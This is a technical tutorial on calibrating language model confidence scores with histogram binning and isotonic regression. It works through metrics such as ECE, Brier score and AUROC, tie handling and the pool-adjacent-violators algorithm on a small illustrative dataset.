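# Histogram binning and isotonic regression for calibrating language model confidence

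## What is being corrected, and what counts as a good correction

A language model's answer can come with a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance the answer is right. These scores are often wrong in a consistent way. For example, of all the answers with a score near 0.9, perhaps seven in ten are correct. Recalibration changes the score but not the answer. Someone collects a batch of answers, marks each one right or wrong, works out how often answers with a given score were right, and from then on reports that frequency in place of the score. Histogram binning does this by dividing the range of scores into intervals and returning the share of correct answers in each. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function that fits the right-or-wrong marks with the least squared error. Neither method assumes a formula for the correction. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan introduced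 both methods to classifier calibration in 2001 and 2002.

### Where the raw score comes from

The number before correction is the *raw score*. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token it might write next, so the cheapest raw score is some average of the probabilities of the tokens it did write. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compare four such averages on mathematical problems: the arithmetic or the geometric mean, over the whole response or over the final answer only. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 0.73 and the geometric mean 0.71. (The plain product, 0.36, would penalise long answers for being long.)

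These averages measure how likely the tokens were given the text before them, not the chance that the answer is correct. A wrong number can be almost certain when it follows a flawed derivation. On GSMHard, a set of difficult math questions, Ma and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got 35% right, while the mean probability of its answer tokens was off by 0.62 on average.

Another way to get a score is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and took the probability of "True" as the score. Ma and colleagues divide that probability by the sum for both options, so 0.6 for "True" and 0.2 for "False" give a raw score of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probability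 of "True" was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5 when the prompt had no worked examples, and that adding a few examples helped.

Both routes need token probabilities, but many companies now offer their models only through interfaces that restrict access to these probabilities. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, call this closed-box access. The remaining option is to ask the model for its confidence and use the number it writes, called the *stated confidence*. In an early experiment, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) trained GPT-3 to do this. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) then found that large models trained with human feedback could often do it without specific training, and with better calibration than their token probabilities.

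A stated confidence is a string of tokens such as "Confidence: 80%", as *ConfTuner* (2025) notes, so a script has to extract the number. These numbers are also coarse: *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they lie mostly between 80% and 100%, often at multiples of 5. A model that used only multiples of 5 in that range could produce only five distinct raw scores, however many questions it answered.

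### Correct or not: a problem with two outcomes

Fitting a correction also requires a *correctness label*, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not, whether the answer is a date, a proof or an essay. Ma and colleagues allow several ways of assigning the label, including an exact match with a reference answer, agreement in meaning, or judgment by another language model.

Calibrating a classifier with a thousand classes requires deciding whether to correct all thousand probabilities or only the highest. A free-form answer has no list of classes. Each answer contributes one score and one label, so the correction is simply a function from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, make the same reduction for classifiers by keeping only the probability of the top prediction and using the label to record whether that prediction was right.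 In both cases, calibration methods for any yes-or-no event, such as rain tomorrow, apply unchanged.

The corrected confidence is the chance that the grading procedure marks the answer as correct, which can differ from the chance that the answer is right. Ma and colleagues graded answers with a program that looked for the final number after a fixed delimiter. One of their models, a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had been trained to favour a different answer format, and they suspect that this mismatch is the main reason for its low accuracy in their tests. A correction fitted to labels like these would lower the confidence of answers that were right.

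### Twelve answers, and four ways to measure a confidence

Here are twelve invented answers in order of raw score.

| Raw score | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean score is 9.51/12 = 0.79 and the accuracy is 7/12 = 0.58, so the scores are too high by 0.21 on average.

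A confidence is *calibrated* if, for every value $p$, a share $p$ of the answers with confidence $p$ are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard explanation of calibration, which is that 80 of 100 predictions at 0.8 should be right. No finite sample is enough to check this exactly when the scores vary continuously, because too few answers share the same score. For example, only one of the twelve answers has a score of 0.85, and it is correct, so the share correct at that score is 1 out of 1.

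The usual way round this is to group neighbouring scores into bins. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and share correct, and its binned estimate is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, with mean confidence $\text{conf}_b$ and share correct $\text{acc}_b$. In three bins of four answers, the twelve have mean scores of 0.61, 0.82 and 0.95 and shares correct of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. The ECE is (0.36 + 0.07 + 0.20)/3 = 0.21. Bins of width 0.1 give 0.25 for the same twelve answers, so an ECE means little unless one knows the bins behind it.

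The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, so it is computed without bins. Lower is better. Here it is (0.52² + 0.58² + 0.37² + …)/12 = 2.81/12 = 0.234. The wrong answer with confidence 0.91 contributes 0.83 of the 2.81. For comparison, a constant confidence of 0.5 always gives a Brier score of 0.25.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a correct answer scores above an incorrect one, with ties counting half. Seven correct and five incorrect answers make 35 pairs, and the correct answer has the higher score in 28 of them, so the AUROC is 28/35 = 0.80. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving all twelve would leave it at 0.80 but ruin their calibration. This is what Kadavath and colleagues mean when they describe AUROC as unaffected by calibration.

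*Resolution* is how far the confidences separate answers with different chances of being correct. It is calculated as the average squared difference between each bin's share of correct answers and the overall accuracy. For the three bins of four answers, it is ((0.25 − 0.58)² + (0.75 − 0.58)² + (0.75 − 0.58)²)/3 = 0.056. The maximum is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.243, reached only if each bin's answers are all right or all wrong.

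### Calibrated and useless

Replacing all twelve scores with the average accuracy, 7/12, gives every answer a confidence of about 0.58. This confidence is perfectly calibrated on these answers, so the ECE is zero, but it can't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a set of images, half of dogs and half of cats, and a model that outputs 0.5 for each one.

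The Brier score exposes the trick because it contains both qualities. When a confidence takes a limited number of distinct values,

$$\text{Brier} = \text{squared calibration error} + a(1-a) - \text{resolution},$$

with $a$ the overall accuracy and the squared calibration error averaged over answers. For the constant, this is 0 + 0.243 − 0 = 0.243.

Compare a crude but honest correction: subtract 0.21 from every raw score.

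| Confidence reported | ECE (three bins of four; one bin for the constant) | Brier score | Resolution (same bins) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.21 | 0.234 | 0.056 | 0.80 |
| Raw score minus 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.056 | 0.80 |
| Always 0.58 | 0 | 0.243 | 0 | 0.50 |

By ECE the constant wins easily. By Brier score it is worse than the raw scores it was supposed to improve.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments on tabular data and images, ranks corrections by how much they lower the Brier score on data not used for fitting. The ranking relies on the fact that a correction whose only input is the original score cannot add resolution. Such a correction keeps all the resolution if it never maps two different scores to the same confidence, and otherwise it may lose some. Any fall in the Brier score must therefore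 come from better calibration, and any lost resolution counts against the correction. On the twelve answers, with none held out, subtraction lowers the Brier score by 0.044 and the constant raises it by 0.009. The change in Brier score seems the right standard for a single number, though someone who needs "90%" to mean 90% will still want to look at calibration separately.

### Parametric and non-parametric maps

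A *recalibration map* is the fitted function that turns a raw score into a corrected confidence. A *parametric map* has a fixed formula with a few parameters to fit. The common formulas work on the logit of the score, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and turn the result back into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Temperature scaling has one parameter, $T$, and returns $\sigma(\text{logit}(p)/T)$; with $T = 2$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Platt scaling, which Platt (1999) devised to get probabilities from support vector machines, has two parameters and returns $\sigma(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b)$. One usually picks the parameters that minimise the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Temperature scaling of a single score leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it. The four lowest of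 the twelve scores are all above 0.5, but only one of those four answers is correct. Platt scaling can move these scores below 0.5 because $b$ shifts their logits.

A calibration method is *non-parametric* if the shape of its curve is not fixed in advance. The labels set the height of each step and, in isotonic regression, also the number and position of the steps. (Usage varies. Guo and colleagues class isotonic regression as non-parametric, while Kumar and colleagues list it with Platt and temperature scaling.) Non-parametric methods still fit numbers to the data. Histogram binning with ten bins fits ten, while Platt scaling fits two. The stepped curve can take shapes that a sigmoid cannot, but each step has to be estimated from the labels that fall there. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes the resulting steps as only as fine as the data allow. *Fine-grained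 Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) sets aside both histogram binning and isotonic regression for this reason, judging them too prone to overfitting at the usual size of software engineering benchmarks.

### Why the test answers must be different ones

A correction can easily overfit the twelve answers. A map that sends each score to its own label (0.52 to 0, 0.63 to 1, 0.91 to 0, and so on) has an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0 and an AUROC of 1 on these answers. But it will give the next answer with a score of 0.91 a confidence of 0, because one earlier answer at that score was wrong. The figures for "raw score minus 0.21" also make that correction look better than it is, though by less, because the 0.21 came from the same twelve labels.

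Recalibration needs two sets of labelled answers, a *calibration set* for fitting the map and a test set for judging it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of stated confidence, fits its maps on half of the labelled scores and evaluates them on the other half. Ma and colleagues split GSMHard into 919 answers for calibration and 400 for testing.

Keeping the sets apart guards against memorised labels but not against a change in the questions, and Guo and colleagues state as an assumption that both sets come from the same distribution. Calibration can get worse when this assumption fails. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on GSMHard and applied the map to GSM8K, where the model is right far more often. This raised the ECE by 0.19 over that of the uncorrected scores. A map fitted on GSM8K and applied to GSMHard lowered the ECE by 0.21.

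## Fitting histogram binning

Zadrozny and Elkan first tried histogram binning on a charity's mailing list in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (2001). A letter cost $0.68, so writing to someone who would give $20 if they gave at all was worthwhile only if their chance of giving was above 0.68/20 = 3.4%. Ranking the donors would not show who was above that threshold. One of their classifiers, naive Bayes, treats each fact about a person as separate evidence. Because the facts overlap, it counts the same evidence more than once and gives scores too close to 0 or 1, but it usually puts people in about the right order. Binning uses that order to group people, then estimates each group's probability of giving from the labels.

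### The procedure

1. Sort the calibration answers by raw score, keeping each label with its score.
2. Cut the sorted list into groups of equal size. These are the bins.
3. Record the edges, which are the scores where one bin stops and the next starts.
4. Average the labels in each bin, which gives the share correct.
5. For a new answer, find the bin that contains its raw score and return that bin's average.

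Splitting the twelve answers from the previous section into three bins of four gives bins in which 1/4, 3/4 and 3/4 of the answers are correct. If each edge is halfway between the scores on either side of it, the edges are at 0.72 and 0.895. New answers with raw scores of 0.82 and 0.95 then fall in different bins, but both get a confidence of 0.75. Because the top two bins have the same output, the fitted map has only two distinct outputs, and removing the edge at 0.895 would not change it.

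*Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) puts each edge exactly on a calibration score, rather than halfway between two, and leaves that answer's label out of the averages, which makes the method easier to analyse. With edges at 0.74 and 0.91, the three averages become 1/4, 2/3 and 3/3. Removing one label moved the top bin's average from 0.75 to 1 because the bin held only four answers. In a bin of 100 answers, removing one label changes the average by at most 0.01.

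Zadrozny and Elkan used ten bins on 95,412 people, so each average came from about 9,500 labels. The 919 GSMHard answers that Ma and colleagues set aside for calibration would give 92 per bin. (How many bins a given number of labels can support is a question for a later section.)

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

The steps above produce *equal-mass bins*. Many implementations skip the sorting and cut the interval from 0 to 1 into *equal-width bins* instead. The two methods give quite different maps on the twelve answers.

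| Bins | Range of raw scores | Answers | Correct | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| | 0.8 to 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Equal mass | below 0.72 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| | 0.72 to 0.895 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| | above 0.895 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

The equal-width map has two empty bins and one that returns a confidence of 0 because its only two answers happened to be wrong. The map also depends on the convention for scores that fall on a bin boundary. One answer scored exactly 0.80, and the table puts it in the upper bin. Putting it in the lower bin would change the last two confidences from 0.67 and 0.71 to 0.50 and 0.83.

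The main objection to equal-width bins is that some can be sparse. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Distribution-free binary classification* that some bins may get too few calibration answers to estimate the true share correct well. On credit card default data, Gupta and Ramdas found that equal-width binning did well for the typical case, because most cases fell in well-filled bins, but badly when they required every bin to be accurate at once. Language model scores are likely to leave some bins sparse because they tend to cluster near the top of the range. An answer with a score of 0.3 is rare, so its corrected confidence would come from a handful of labels.

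With equal-mass bins, each bin's average uses about the same number of labels, but the bins are wide where scores are scarce. In the table, raw scores of 0.10 and 0.70 are both mapped to 0.25.

Equal-width bins have one advantage in that their edges are known before anyone has seen a score. Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025) rely on this in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* to calibrate a model whose labelled data sit on many separate devices. Each device counts the positive and negative examples in each bin and sends only the counts. A server adds them up and divides each bin's positives by its total. Equal-mass bins would need an extra round of communication to agree on the edges. When one person holds the whole calibration set, equal-mass bins seem the better default, as long as the scores are mostly distinct.

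### Empty bins, small bins and unfamiliar scores

In an empty bin, the share correct is 0/0, and a program may return an error, "not a number", or zero without warning. The simplest fix is to merge the empty bin with its nearest occupied neighbour. For the twelve answers, this makes one bin from 0 to 0.6 containing two wrong answers.

That bin still returns 0, which is far too strong a statement to make from two labels. If a single answer with a confidence of 0 turns out to be right, the log loss is infinite. The usual remedy is to add *pseudo-counts*, invented answers that pull the average towards some moderate value. Zadrozny and Elkan describe two versions, which they applied to the leaves of decision trees, but the arithmetic is the same for bins. With $k$ correct answers out of $n$ in a bin, the Laplace correction adds one correct and one incorrect answer:

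$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

This pulls every bin towards 1/2, which makes little sense when the model is right 90% of the time. The other version, *m-estimation*, pulls towards the overall accuracy $a$ with the weight of $m$ invented answers:

$$\frac{k+a\,m}{n+m}.$$

| Equal-width bin | Correct | No smoothing | Laplace | m-estimation, m = 2 | m-estimation, m = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
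| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The last column uses Zadrozny and Elkan's rule of thumb, which is to choose $m$ so that $a\,m$ is about 10. Their data had a base rate of 5% and thousands of examples. With twelve answers, the rule removes most of the differences between bins, and even in a bin with 90 correct out of 100, it lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.85. With $m = 2$, the same bin gets 0.894, which is about the right amount of smoothing for a well-filled bin.

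Smoothing also gives an empty bin a value, but the value is poor. With m-estimation, the empty bin from 0.2 to 0.4 gets the overall accuracy of 0.58, twice the confidence of the bin above it. Merging bins before smoothing avoids this.

New answers can also score lower or higher than anything in the calibration set. Gupta and Ramdas extend the first bin down to 0 and the last bin up to 1, so these answers get the value of the nearest bin. This is harmless for a score just outside the range, but on the twelve-answer map, a raw score of 0.10 gets a confidence of 0.25 based on answers that all scored at least 0.52.

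If new answers come from the same distribution as the $n$ calibration answers and no scores are tied, a new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined order, so it falls outside the calibration range with probability $2/(n+1)$. That is 15% for twelve calibration answers but only 0.2% for 919. If 5% of new scores fall outside the range of a calibration set that large, the questions have probably changed, and the whole calibration map may be unreliable.

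### Tied scores

Everything so far assumes that most raw scores are distinct, but stated confidences often repeat. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers. Sorting all of Gemini's answers into ten equal-mass bins would put six of the nine edges at exactly 100.

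To see what goes wrong, suppose that the twelve answers keep their labels but come with stated confidences instead.

| Stated confidence | Labels, in file order | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.57 |
| 1.00 | 1, 1 | 1.00 |

Three bins of four answers split the seven answers at confidence 0.95, putting one in the first bin, four in the second and two in the third. The fraction of correct answers in each bin then depends on the order in which the tied answers are stored. In file order, the fractions are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. If the seven were stored in reverse, they would be 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75. In either case, a new answer at 0.95 has no obvious bin.

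A common coding shortcut, sorting (score, label) pairs, makes this worse because it orders tied scores by their labels. The three wrong answers at 0.95 then come before the four right ones, and the averages rise from 0.25 to 0.50 to 1.00 only because of the sorting.

Ties also affect bins that are used only to measure calibration. If equal-mass bins split a group of answers with the same confidence, ECE counts chance differences in accuracy between the parts as calibration error.

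**Random tie-breaking.** Gupta and Ramdas handle ties by adding a tiny random number to every score before sorting. Each score $s$ becomes

$$\frac{s+\delta U}{1+\delta},$$

where $U$ is a random draw between 0 and 1, $\delta$ is very small, and the division keeps the result within the interval from 0 to 1. Each new answer gets its own fresh draw before the look-up. The order among tied answers is now random and can't depend on the labels, and the proofs that need distinct scores go through. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, who apply equal-mass binning to the stated confidences of Mistral and Gemma models, assume distinct scores in their guarantee and point to this randomisation as the way to drop the assumption.

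$\delta$ must be large enough to change the scores in floating-point arithmetic. Gupta and Ramdas give $10^{-20}$ as an example, but in double precision 0.95 + 10⁻²⁰ is still exactly 0.95, so no tie would break. The default of Manggala and colleagues, $10^{-10}$, is large enough.

Random tie-breaking is theoretically sound but gives odd results in a product. With the first set of bins above, two new answers that both had a stated confidence of 95% could get corrected confidences of 0.25 and 0.75 purely by chance. Because the random draw is unrelated to which answer is right, this spread only increases the expected Brier score. Giving every 0.95 answer the average of its possible outputs would avoid that increase.

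A simpler option is to accept the ties and give each stated value its own bin. Before smoothing, the map for the invented answers is the last column of the table, so 0.80 becomes 0.33, 0.95 becomes 0.57 and 1.00 stays at 1.00. The 1.00 bin holds only two answers, so its estimate is unreliable without smoothing. Dai and Wang in effect report one entry of such a map for each model. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers where it stated 95, its most common value, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of those where it stated 100.

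Rare values still need merging. GPT-5.2 used 21 different values, and the 18 least common made up about 15% of its answers. In a calibration set of 500, that is about 74 answers, or about four per value. A workable rule is to give each common value its own bin and merge the rest with their neighbours until each bin reaches a minimum size. Manggala and colleagues suggest starting with a minimum of 50. Bin edges should fall between stated values, for example at 0.925 and 0.975.

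Equal-width bins easily break that last rule because their round edges coincide with round confidences. In double-precision arithmetic, 3 × 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.6, so a stated 0.6 can land in the bin below the one intended. A stated 100% causes a bigger problem. In the basic algorithm of Gupta and Ramdas, each bin excludes its upper edge and the highest edge is 1, so a score of exactly 1 belongs to no bin and the formula returns 0. This can't matter for the continuous scores the algorithm assumes, but it would change Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common stated confidence from 100% to zero. Including 1 in the last bin, as Gupta and colleagues do, fixes the problem.

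Token probabilities, when available, can break most ties before fitting. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B produced only eight different confidence values on a set of film-review sentences, and that more than half of the sentences received exactly 95%. They replaced each digit with the probability-weighted average of the digits the model might have written. For example, if the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the score is 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. This turned the eight values into 630. Across four datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the finer order contains only a little information about correctness.

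### When confidence falls as the score rises

Histogram binning can assign a lower confidence to a higher raw score. If the twelve answers are split into six bins of two, the bins' confidences, in order of raw score, are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1. A raw score of 0.88 therefore gets a confidence of 1, while 0.91 gets 0.5.

When a bin has a lower observed accuracy than the bin below it, the cause is usually noise. For example, if two neighbouring bins of 50 answers each have true accuracies of 0.78 and 0.82, the difference between their observed accuracies has a standard deviation of 0.08, twice the true difference. The lower bin will show the higher accuracy about one time in four. Using fewer bins makes such reversals rarer because each bin's average is steadier and the true accuracies are further apart.

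Some drops in accuracy at higher stated confidence may be real, though. Dai and Wang interpret a model's most common stated value more as a default output than as a judgment about the particular answer. If a model outputs 100 by default and 95 only when it assesses the particular answer, its answers at 95 could well be right more often. Histogram binning with one bin per stated value would show this, given enough labels. Isotonic regression doesn't allow accuracy to fall as confidence rises, so it would assign both values their average accuracy.

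## Fitting isotonic regression

Isotonic regression removes reversals by averaging across them. To write down its least-squares problem, number the calibration answers from 1 to $n$ in order of raw score, with correctness labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The fitted confidences $\theta_i$ solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\theta_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_1\le\theta_2\le\dots\le\theta_n.$$

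Without the monotonicity constraint, the solution would be $\theta_i = y_i$, which just reproduces the labels. The raw scores affect the fit only through their order, so squaring them or taking their logits first would not change the fitted values.

### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

If the lower-scoring of two answers is right and the higher-scoring one is wrong, their labels in order of score are 1 and 0. Isotonic regression doesn't allow fitted values to decrease as the score rises, so the fit with the least squared error gives both answers the average label, 0.5. The *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm* (PAV) repeats this averaging until no fitted value is lower than the one before it.

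1. Sort the answers by raw score.
2. Make the next answer a block of its own, with its label as the block's value.
3. If the block before it has a higher value, merge the two. The value of the merged block is the share correct among all its answers.
4. Compare the merged block with the one before it, and keep merging until the order is right. Then go back to step 2.

On the twelve answers, the algorithm merges four times.

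| Raw score added | Label | Merged with | Block values so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.58 | 0, 0 | – | 0, 0 |
| 0.63 | 1 | – | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.63 | 0, 0, 1/2 |
| 0.74 | 1 | – | 0, 0, 1/2, 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.74 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0.85, 0.88 | 1, 1 | – | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0.88, then 0.85 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3 |
| 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 | 1, 1, 1 | – | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1, 1 |

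Joining neighbours with equal values gives the final map, which is 0 for the first two answers, 0.5 for the next four, 2/3 for the next three and 1 for the last three.

Once the answers are sorted, the algorithm takes time proportional to $n$, the number of answers. Each merge reduces the number of blocks by one, so there are at most $n-1$ merges, and each merge only adds the two blocks' counts of answers and their counts of correct answers. Sorting is slower, taking time proportional to $n \log n$.

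There is also a formula for each fitted value, which Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, use in a proof:

$$\theta_k=\min_{j\ge k}\ \max_{i\le k}\ \bar y_{i:j},$$

where $\bar y_{i:j}$ is the share correct among answers $i$ to $j$. Take the answer at 0.88. For each possible right end of a stretch containing it, find the left end that gives the highest share correct. Stretches ending at 0.88 reach 1, those ending at 0.91 reach 2/3, and those ending at 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99 reach 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. The smallest of these is 2/3, as before. The formula is handy for checking a single value, but PAV avoids looking at all those stretches.

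### From bio-assay to classifier scores

Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955) described the procedure in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*. They considered a series of events whose probabilities cannot rise along the series, with a number of trials and successes for each event. Where the observed success rate rose from one event to the next, they pooled the neighbours' trials and successes into one rate, and repeated this until the rates were in order. Calibration uses the opposite order, from low to high. The paper's examples were bio-assay, which measures a drug's strength by how test animals respond to different doses, and the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell near its target.

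Ayer and colleagues remarked that an investigator might well group observations like this on intuition alone, and they proved that the pooled rates are the maximum likelihood estimates, meaning that no other probabilities in the permitted order make the observed data more likely. For right-or-wrong labels, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the log loss. PAV therefore minimises both the squared error and the log loss, because the share correct within a block is the best single value for both. With Platt scaling, fitting the two parameters by squared error generally gives a different curve from fitting them by log loss.

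Zadrozny and Elkan applied isotonic regression to classifier scores in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (2002), a year after their work on binning. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil credit them with the idea in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (2007).

### Perfect on its own calibration set

The fitted map is a form of histogram binning in which the labels determine the bin edges. Equal-mass binning split the twelve answers into three groups of four without using the labels. Isotonic regression split them into groups of two, four, three and three, with each edge placed where the labels supported a rise in confidence.

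Each block's value is the share of its answers that are correct, so the map is perfectly calibrated on the answers used to fit it. Two of the four answers with a confidence of 0.5 are right, as are two of the three with a confidence of 2/3. Rossellini and colleagues note that this follows only from averaging within blocks. If someone shuffled the labels at random before fitting, the blocks would change, but the ECE on those answers would still be zero.

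A low Brier score on the calibration set is just as uninformative. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that the isotonic fit can't have a higher Brier score there than the raw scores. Isotonic regression picks the non-decreasing function of the raw scores with the lowest Brier score, and leaving the scores unchanged is one such function. Every temperature map and every Platt map with a positive slope is also non-decreasing, so isotonic regression's Brier score on its own calibration set is always at least as low as theirs.

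| Confidence, measured on the twelve answers used for fitting | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score (ECE in three bins of four) | 0.21 | 0.234 | 0.80 |
| Histogram binning, three bins of four | 0 | 0.188 | 0.73 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0.139 | 0.86 |

AUROC rises because the map creates ties, even though it never reverses the order of two answers. The wrong answer at 0.91 used to outrank the right ones at 0.85 and 0.88. Now it ties with them, and each tie counts as half a correct ordering. The effect can also be seen on the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers above a threshold against the share of wrong ones as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under this curve is the AUROC. Reversals put dents in the curve, and Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil found that PAV gives the same result as stretching a string over the dents.

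This makes a reported rise in AUROC hard to interpret. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026), a study of predicting whether a model's answers are correct, used recalibrated stated confidences as a baseline. Isotonic regression raised the AUROC from 0.610 to 0.644, while Platt scaling left it at 0.610. If any of the 1,953 answers used to compute these figures were also used for fitting, part of the rise follows automatically from the fit. On new answers, merging scores raises AUROC only where the raw scores really rank answers in the wrong order.

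The fitted map's Brier score of 0.139 is a poor guide to how well it would do on new answers, because it is measured on the same twelve answers used to fit the map. If we fit the map to eleven answers, predict the twelfth by interpolating between its neighbours, and repeat this until each answer has been left out once, the Brier score rises to 0.34. That is worse than the raw scores (0.234) and worse than predicting each answer with the average accuracy of the other eleven (0.29). Without the wrong answer at 0.91, the map is 1 from 0.85 upwards, so it gives that answer a confidence of 1. Without the right answer at 0.63, it gives that answer a confidence of 0.

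Twelve answers are far too few for isotonic regression. With more labels the problem shrinks, and Rossellini and colleagues prove that the ECE on new answers tends to zero whatever the data distribution. The fit is too optimistic here because the blocks are small and their starting points also depend on the labels. The top block begins just after the last wrong answer, so it contains only right ones by construction. If answers in that range were really right 80% of the time, three right answers in a row would still turn up about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

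Letting the labels set the bin edges can also invalidate a guarantee on the error rate. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, looks for a confidence threshold above which a model may answer without human review, with a proven limit on its error rate. Shen uses the same 200 labelled answers to fit the recalibration map and to select the threshold. This is valid with Platt scaling, because the order of the raw scores alone determines which groups of answers a threshold can select. With isotonic regression, the labels determine the groups, so the proof fails. One way to keep the guarantee is to choose the threshold on a separate set of labelled answers.

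### Ties, gaps and scores out of range

Answers with the same raw score need the same confidence. The constraint in *Isotonic regression*, the guide to scikit-learn's popular Python implementation, guarantees this by requiring $\theta_i \le \theta_j$ whenever answer $i$ scores no higher than answer $j$, so tied answers get equal values. In practice, one first replaces each group of tied answers with the fraction that are correct, weighted by the number of answers in the group, and then runs PAV on the groups. scikit-learn does the equivalent with a method that Jan de Leeuw published in 1977.

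In the previous section, the share of correct answers was 0.33 at a stated confidence of 0.80, 0.57 at 0.95 and 1 at 1.00. These shares already rise with confidence, so isotonic regression leaves them unchanged and returns the same map as binning with one bin per stated value. The order of the answers in the file makes no difference. A home-made version that skips the grouping and sorts (score, label) pairs goes as wrong here as it does with binning. In this version, PAV gives the three wrong answers at 0.95 a confidence of 0.25 and the four right ones a confidence of 1.

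PAV only gives values at the calibration scores, so the scores between them need interpolation. Between two neighbouring scores in the same block, the value is the one they share. Between blocks, the function can be either a step or a straight line, according to lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich. scikit-learn uses the straight line. In the example with twelve answers, a new score of 0.60 lies between 0.58, with a confidence of 0, and 0.63, with a confidence of 0.5. Taking the value at the nearest calibration score gives 0, and the straight line gives 0.2.

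How often this matters depends on the size of the calibration set. In the twelve-answer map, three of the 13 equally likely places for a new score are gaps between blocks, so 23% of new answers would fall in a gap. If a map fitted to 919 answers had 20 blocks, the share would be 19/920, or 2%. Steps seem slightly preferable because each confidence is then the share of correct answers in an actual group. The proof by Rossellini and colleagues also requires steps, since it assigns every new score to one of the fitted blocks.

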